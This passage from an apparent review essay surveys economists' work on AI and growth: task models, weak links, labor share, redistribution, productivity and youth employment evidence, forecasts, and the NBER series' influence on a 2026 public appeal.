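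Aghion and colleagues also give reasons why an explosion might not happen even then. Good ideas may run out. They write that an AI could be a much better fisherman than any human researcher, but "it would not change what is in the pond". The laws of nature may also limit some essential activities. Computers have become more than a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while the efficiency of power plants has improved modestly and has a physical limit. Economic growth did not accelerate as computing got faster, which suggests that something other than computing was holding it back.

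An AI that keeps making itself more intelligent might do intellectual work almost without limit and still raise output only modestly, if output also requires physical tasks that it can't improve much. Growth would be explosive if the AI could also find ways to improve those tasks without limit. AI could also slow growth by weakening the incentive to invent. If some steps of an invention still need people, and each new product displaces the last one almost at once, nobody will earn enough from those steps to make them worth doing.

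### Francois on the work left to people

Francois (2019), the chapter's discussant, responded most directly to the possibility of full automation. In his *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, he considered a world in which machines do everything better than people, including inventing better machines.

Francois's first concern was who would own the machines. Countries normally let innovators keep much of what they earn because heavy taxes would discourage innovation. Once machines could improve themselves, a government could nationalize them without reducing growth. But Francois expected the machines to appear first in countries that tax innovation lightly, such as the United States, and he thought those countries might find it especially hard to take the profits from the last generation of human inventors. The owners could also become rich enough to control politics.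 He pointed out that Soviet elites held power for decades after losing the cooperation of their people, even without the help of intelligent robots.

Francois nevertheless thought people would still have the work of managing the machines' goals. A society might program its machines in 2035 to maximize human welfare, but by 2050 its people might care about other mammals as much as themselves. Somebody would then have to find out what the machines are doing, explain it to the public, establish what the public now wants and change the goals. This work grows as more people have a say. Francois argued that people can't delegate it to machines built around the goals of 2035. He also didn't think a society could settle its goals once and for all, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual preferences into a social ranking meets a short list of reasonable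 conditions.

This is a good reason for people to keep certain decisions, but a weaker reason to expect that doing so will create jobs. Much political activity is unpaid today, and machines could do most of the explaining and consulting. Francois also assumed that fail-safes would stop any machine from pursuing goals that harm people, so his account leaves out the case in which people lose control of the machines.

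### Who gets the income

Innovation can make everyone better off only if the winners compensate the losers. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined when that happens in their chapter of the 2019 volume. As Agrawal and colleagues summarize the argument, people in an ideal economy could sign contracts in advance to share the gains, so an innovation would leave nobody worse off. Real markets don't offer such contracts, and redistributing income afterward is costly.

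For example, suppose a new machine earns its owners $30 and costs workers $20, for a net gain of $10. If transfers are free, the owners can pay the workers $25, leaving both groups $5 ahead. But if the owners must spend $2 to get $1 to the workers, making up the workers' loss takes $40, more than the owners gained, so no transfer can make both groups better off.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that where direct redistribution isn't feasible, other rules might partly replace it. Shorter patents, for instance, would move some of the innovators' profits to workers, who would gain as consumers. They also thought that machines more capable than people would probably increase inequality further.

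Another approach is to influence which technologies get invented. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) found that an innovation is better for workers if it makes labor more productive rather than replacing it, if the goods involved take a lot of labor to produce, and if the workers who benefit have low incomes. One of their examples is intelligent assistants that make people better at their jobs. In the latest version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering technology does more good in countries with less efficient safety nets. They also find that as technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first but decline past a certain point, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. Any remaining steering should aim increasingly at human well-being rather than labor productivity. A government that expects full automation therefore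 has less reason to protect jobs.

Jeffrey Sachs (2019), in *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income*, thought the shift of income toward capital had begun long before AI. Labor's share of income in agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing fell from 61.7 percent in 1987 to 48.9 percent about three decades later. Labor's share rose in professional services and government, and because the economy was also moving toward services, the national figures hid much of the decline until about 2000. Sachs attributed most of the decline to automation, which fits the pattern because goods production is the easiest work to automate. But goods production is also the work most exposed to foreign competition, and he acknowledged that trade, weaker unions and monopoly power may have contributed.

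Until then, automation had mostly shifted income from less educated workers to more educated ones. Workers without a bachelor's degree received 72.7 percent of all labor income in 1975 and 46.1 percent four decades later. Sachs expected AI to shift income from educated workers as well, to the owners of business capital. In his simulations, people respond to automation by staying in school longer. When machines also take over the work of college graduates, everyone either earns an advanced degree or never finishes college. The labor share still falls sharply. These results are illustrative, because he hadn't fitted the model to US data. He also assumed that anyone can earn an advanced degree. Without that assumption, people with rare abilities would earn a lasting premium.

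Cowen replied to such worries that workers are also consumers. If software makes education and manufactured goods much cheaper, people who lose their jobs or take pay cuts recover part of the loss through lower prices. How much they recover depends on competition. In the 2026 volume, Athey and Fiona Scott Morton describe a "double harm" in countries that import AI, where jobs are lost while monopoly suppliers of AI reduce what workers' wages can buy.

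Cowen was less optimistic about poorer countries, because companies that automate have less reason to move production to places with low wages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) similarly warned that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from half a century of integration into the world economy. AI tends to reduce demand for the labor and natural resources that many of these countries sell, and its profits tend to go to a few dominant firms in rich countries.

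A universal basic income is the best-known proposal for a world with too few jobs. In the 2019 volume, Austan Goolsbee, another former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, thought that separating income from work would be an advantage if AI had already caused high unemployment. In the economy of the time, he expected a basic income to lead many low-paid people to stop working and to shift money away from the very poor. He also asked what would happen to the children of someone who gambled the payment away after the government had abolished other aid.

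Betsey Stevenson separated the question of whether society can find a stable and fair way to distribute income from the question of whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time. Even a generous payment would address only the first. She returned to the second in the 2026 volume, comparing the situation with that of women after household appliances took over much of their work. The comparison is encouraging, but many of those women took paid jobs, which would not be an option if machines did those jobs too.

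### An economy with transformative AI

The authors in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026), *The Economics of Transformative AI*, took such machines as given, as the organizers had asked.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat transformative AI as "genius on demand". They divide knowledge workers into routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, and geniuses, who create new knowledge. A large supply of artificial geniuses pushes human ones toward ever more novel problems and could displace routine workers entirely. At first, though, the new geniuses would be of little use to companies that have designed their workflows to avoid unusual problems. The benefits grow once managers redesign the work to use answers to hard questions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb gave much the same reason for delay in *Power and Prediction*, which dealt with a far less powerful technology.

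In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo asks what people would earn in the long run. He separates essential work from accessory work, which the economy can grow without. People may keep some of the accessory work, but their wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If $5 of computing can do an hour of a lawyer's work, clients have no reason to pay the lawyer more than $5 for that hour.

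The labor share then tends to zero as computing power grows. Suppose that replacing every worker would take 100 units of computing power, and that a unit earns the same whether a machine or a person supplies it. If machines supply another 200 units, labor receives a third of all income. If they supply 9,900, it receives 1 percent. Workers earn the same amount in both cases, so the labor share can approach zero without wages doing so, but nearly all the growth goes to the owners of the machines. The simulation in which labor keeps two-thirds of income gives a different result because it assumes that people always keep a few essential tasks, whereas machines can do all of them in Restrepo's model.

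Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose much of their revenue in such an economy. Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose that governments first shift from taxing labor to taxing consumption, which brings in money whether people live on wages or profits. Later, when autonomous AI systems account for much of the economy, governments would tax the systems directly. In their formula, as Agrawal and colleagues report it, the best tax rate on AI depends on how patient people are rather than on how productive the AI is. One reason patience matters is that a higher tax lets people consume more now but leaves less to invest in future growth.

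Other chapters cover how AI could affect markets and information. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, because it could collect and process the local knowledge that the economist Friedrich Hayek thought planners could never have. Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet show that if AI passes on information too well, producing original information becomes unprofitable and its supply could collapse.

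Charles Jones closes the volume by calculating how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity. He uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, a little below the figures US government agencies use. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $90,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Spending that amount over ten years would take about 11 percent of GDP a year.

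This simplified version counts only people's concern for their own lives and assumes that the spending removes all the risk. Jones's own baseline is about 16 percent of GDP a year, and he concludes that the right amount is probably above 1 percent. The answer depends heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody knows. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the amount worth spending in the simplified version would fall from 11 percent of GDP a year to about 1 percent.

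## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

Economists on both sides mostly use the task model, so much of their disagreement comes down to numbers that someone could, in principle, measure.

### How tightly weak links bind

The most important of these numbers is how much a few hard-to-automate human tasks can hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to estimate this from American history since 1950. Charles Jones had also co-written the growth model in the 2019 volume.

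Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks American businesses had automated, and standard industry statistics don't record that. They considered having research assistants search the literature on each industry but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed at least 100 essential tasks per industry and estimated, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". By the tool's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

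They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly because the share of income that businesses pay for computers has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. A low elasticity predicts this decline, much as it does for farming.

With these numbers, they find that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. A company automates a task once the machine becomes slightly cheaper than the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first, but the gain grows as the machine improves. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their later growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it.

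The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, the gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. If AI continues the pattern seen in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. For the next 75 years it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

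A simpler calculation shows why they expect so little at first. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. If AI took over cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth at the same elasticity. That gain would be 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and output would more than triple at 0.75. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever the displaced workers would produce in new jobs.

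The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones present the work, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the tasks that hold production back, and general-purpose robots will take over those tasks around 2030. Some weak links, such as energy, would remain, but human labor wouldn't be one of them. The blogger also fairly objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But the forecast depends on when robots can do these tasks, and the main evidence for the 2030 date is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, which the blogger assumes will carry over to physical work.

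In mathematics, at least, AI has moved very fast. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong author djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. But mathematics may be the field best suited to AI, since a proof requires no laboratory and a computer can check it.

Most research is slower to test. In the 2026 volume, as Agrawal and colleagues summarize it, Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new things would limit innovation even with unlimited artificial intelligence. If a drug takes two years to design and six to test, an AI that designs it instantly cuts the total from eight years to six. For the same reason, he finds that an AI able to do many research tasks is worth more than one that is brilliant at a few. Sendhil Mullainathan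 and Ashesh Rambachan are more hopeful in the same volume. They think algorithms can turn researchers' hunches into testable hypotheses, which might make experiments better as well as faster.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also find that physical tasks hold research back. Even if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the stock of ideas in their model is only 0.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. They say this is likely a lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

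Direct records of which tasks companies automate would do most to settle the dispute. If the pace stayed near 1.7 percent a year while AI kept improving, weak links would appear to matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think. If laboratory sciences began to speed up as mathematics has, weak links would appear to matter much less.

### Whether the productivity lag is ending

In 2019 the claim that AI's benefits were merely late was hard to check company by company. Raj and Seamans complained that no public data showed which firms used AI. Surveys have since filled much of this gap. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues use. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent, because large firms are more likely to use AI. In 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI in their own tasks.

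Other surveys report higher figures. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that more than half of their firms had already invested in AI. But investing in AI is different from using it, and many smaller firms were only starting. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns about this kind of difference. Some datasets capture companies that invent AI and others capture companies that use it, so they can lead to different conclusions. Researchers now have the data that Raj and Seamans wanted, but they have to choose among the datasets.

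The best direct evidence for a delay comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, collected with the Census Bureau. Factories that adopted AI lost productivity at first. They also accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster on average. This is the J-curve that Brynjolfsson, one of the four researchers, had helped propose, but the finding of faster growth excludes firms that did not get through the dip.

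Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found productivity gains in a broader set of firms. They measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its workers with AI jobs. According to Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, total factor productivity grew 7.5 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024 in firms whose share grew one standard deviation faster, or roughly one extra point a year. Earlier productivity trends, acquisitions and the pandemic don't explain the difference. Much of the gain seems to come from building know-how and systems specific to the firm, which 58 percent of AI jobs involve, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. That fits the argument that companies must reorganize before they benefit from AI.

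These are correlations, however, and ambitious managers may both hire AI specialists and improve their firms in other ways. A firm can also gain at its rivals' expense, which adds little to the national total.

US productivity growth is higher than in the 2010s but not remarkable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reports that output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is well above the 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, but well short of the 2.8 percent during the internet boom. It is also at the low end of the previous two years' range, so growth was not accelerating.

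Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to faster productivity growth. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, conclude that AI is already materially affecting official US productivity figures. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* is more cautious. It says that other causes may have started the rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, though AI may be contributing now. The statistics may also miss some of the benefit. In the 2026 volume, Diane Coyle and a co-author argue that GDP leaves out free digital products and improvements in personalized services.

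Several more years of data should help. If most firms use AI by 2030 and national productivity still grows by about 2 percent a year, it will be much harder to argue that AI's productivity gains are merely delayed. Korinek expects an answer sooner. He told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI spreads and how much productivity it adds, though unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

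### Whether demand for labor holds up

Most research on AI and jobs starts from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could do or speed up 12 of an accountant's 20 tasks, the accountant's exposure is 60 percent.

Researchers don't agree on how to decide which tasks count. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, describes a comparison of five measures that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made. Two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The other three use experts' opinions, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements, and they give systematically higher figures. The five measures differ most for the jobs that people most often call endangered, such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer.

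Exposure is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Korinek and colleagues start from a measure of actual use, by which AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks. They assume that people use AI about one time in ten when they do those tasks, so AI is involved in only about 1.4 percent of all work. Even that figure doesn't show whether jobs will disappear, because an industry can automate quickly and still add jobs, as Bessen found for cloth and steel.

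The effect on workers also depends on whether they can find other work. In the 2026 volume, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre combined exposure to AI with an index of how well workers could adapt to losing their jobs. According to Agrawal and colleagues, exposure and adaptability tend to go together, so many of the most exposed workers are also well placed to move. But 7.2 million American workers, most of them in clerical and administrative jobs, have high exposure and little capacity to adapt. This is an estimate of who would suffer most from displacement, not a forecast of displacement.

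The clearest signs of trouble so far are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment by age and exposure to AI. In the August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, though the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, summarized the overall finding as "No Widespread Displacement". The gap narrows when the researchers account for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings early descriptive indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

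France shows a similar pattern. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. According to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a comparable decline among young workers, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. That gives more reason to doubt that AI is the main cause, although firms might hire fewer beginners because they expect to adopt AI later.

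More studies like the Danish one, in more countries and with data from 2026, could establish whether AI is causing the fall in hiring. In the long run, much depends on how fast new tasks appear, which is harder to observe. Citing Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, Korinek and colleagues say that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, then appeared at about half its pace over the next thirty years. Nobody yet has a comparable figure for generative AI.

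### What economists expect

Korinek, Charles Jones and their co-authors wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their task model, which has an elasticity of 0.5, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, and sales and office workers. The table shows their results for the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
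|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
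| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. Electricians and builders do very well, and office workers do badly. The scenarios barely differ before 2028, so the quiet labor market of 2026 is consistent with all three. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

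Economists expect less. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was for annual growth of 2.5 percent in the years to 2030. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that case, their median forecast for growth around 2050 was only 3.5 percent, with 55 percent of adults in the labor force, down from 62 percent today.

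Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. That suggests better forecasts of AI progress alone won't make economists agree. However, the survey closed before most of the year's results in mathematics, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than the full group invited.

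Published estimates vary just as widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. A Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, reported in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), found that half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

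### The influence of the series

Work from 2026 draws heavily on the series. Jones and Tonetti present their paper as a contribution to the agendas that Agrawal and his co-editors set out in 2019 and 2025, and they build directly on the growth model from the first volume. Korinek and colleagues thank Acemoglu, Restrepo, Benjamin Jones and other contributors to the series for comments. The series helped make task models a standard approach to AI, though Zeira had published one in 1998, long before the first conference.

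The 2025 research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is harder to assess. Besides the topics already mentioned, its nine "Grand Challenges" cover innovation, decision-making power, geoeconomics, information flows and the transition itself. The agenda reached computer scientists in 2026 through the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Much of the list matches the chapters the same three editors had commissioned for their volume, so those chapters are poor evidence that the agenda changed what other economists study.

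The most visible result came in July 2026, outside the NBER, which bans policy recommendations. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the volume's three editors and Tom Cunningham, of the AI evaluation group METR, organized a public appeal with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They called for research and new institutions but named no specific policies. Two days later, the appeal had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

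At least ten of its organizers and signatories had taken part in the series. They include the three editors, as well as Acemoglu, Cowen and Furman from the first volume. Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, also lists Henderson and Andrew Koh, who co-wrote a chapter of the 2026 volume on AI systems that trade and negotiate for themselves. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* names Stiglitz. Jack Clark, who attended in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, also signed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026).

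People could sign without agreeing about the future. Acemoglu used his statement to call for redirecting AI to benefit workers. Lichtenberg recalls that Acemoglu had earlier told Fortune that much of the talk about AI and productivity was "brainless".

The series gave the organizers contacts and a common vocabulary, which probably made such an appeal easier to put together, but the urgency came mainly from progress in AI. The series seems to have followed that progress more than it shaped economists' views of AI. Kahneman raised the possibility of full automation in 2017, but the organizers devoted no meeting to it until 2025, well after ChatGPT was released.

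That delay has also drawn criticism, some of it from the organizers. Agrawal and colleagues record that Brynjolfsson opened the 2025 meeting by saying economists needed to "radically increase our attention to AI". In launching the appeal, he said AI was advancing far faster than economists' understanding of its effects. The first conference had aimed to avoid this gap by planning the research early.

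Others think economists still expect too little of AI. Bayesian Investor credits Charles Jones with taking powerful AI more seriously than many economists do, but objects that his fastest scenario still has people doing essential work for decades. The Anthropic scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues end them at 2030.
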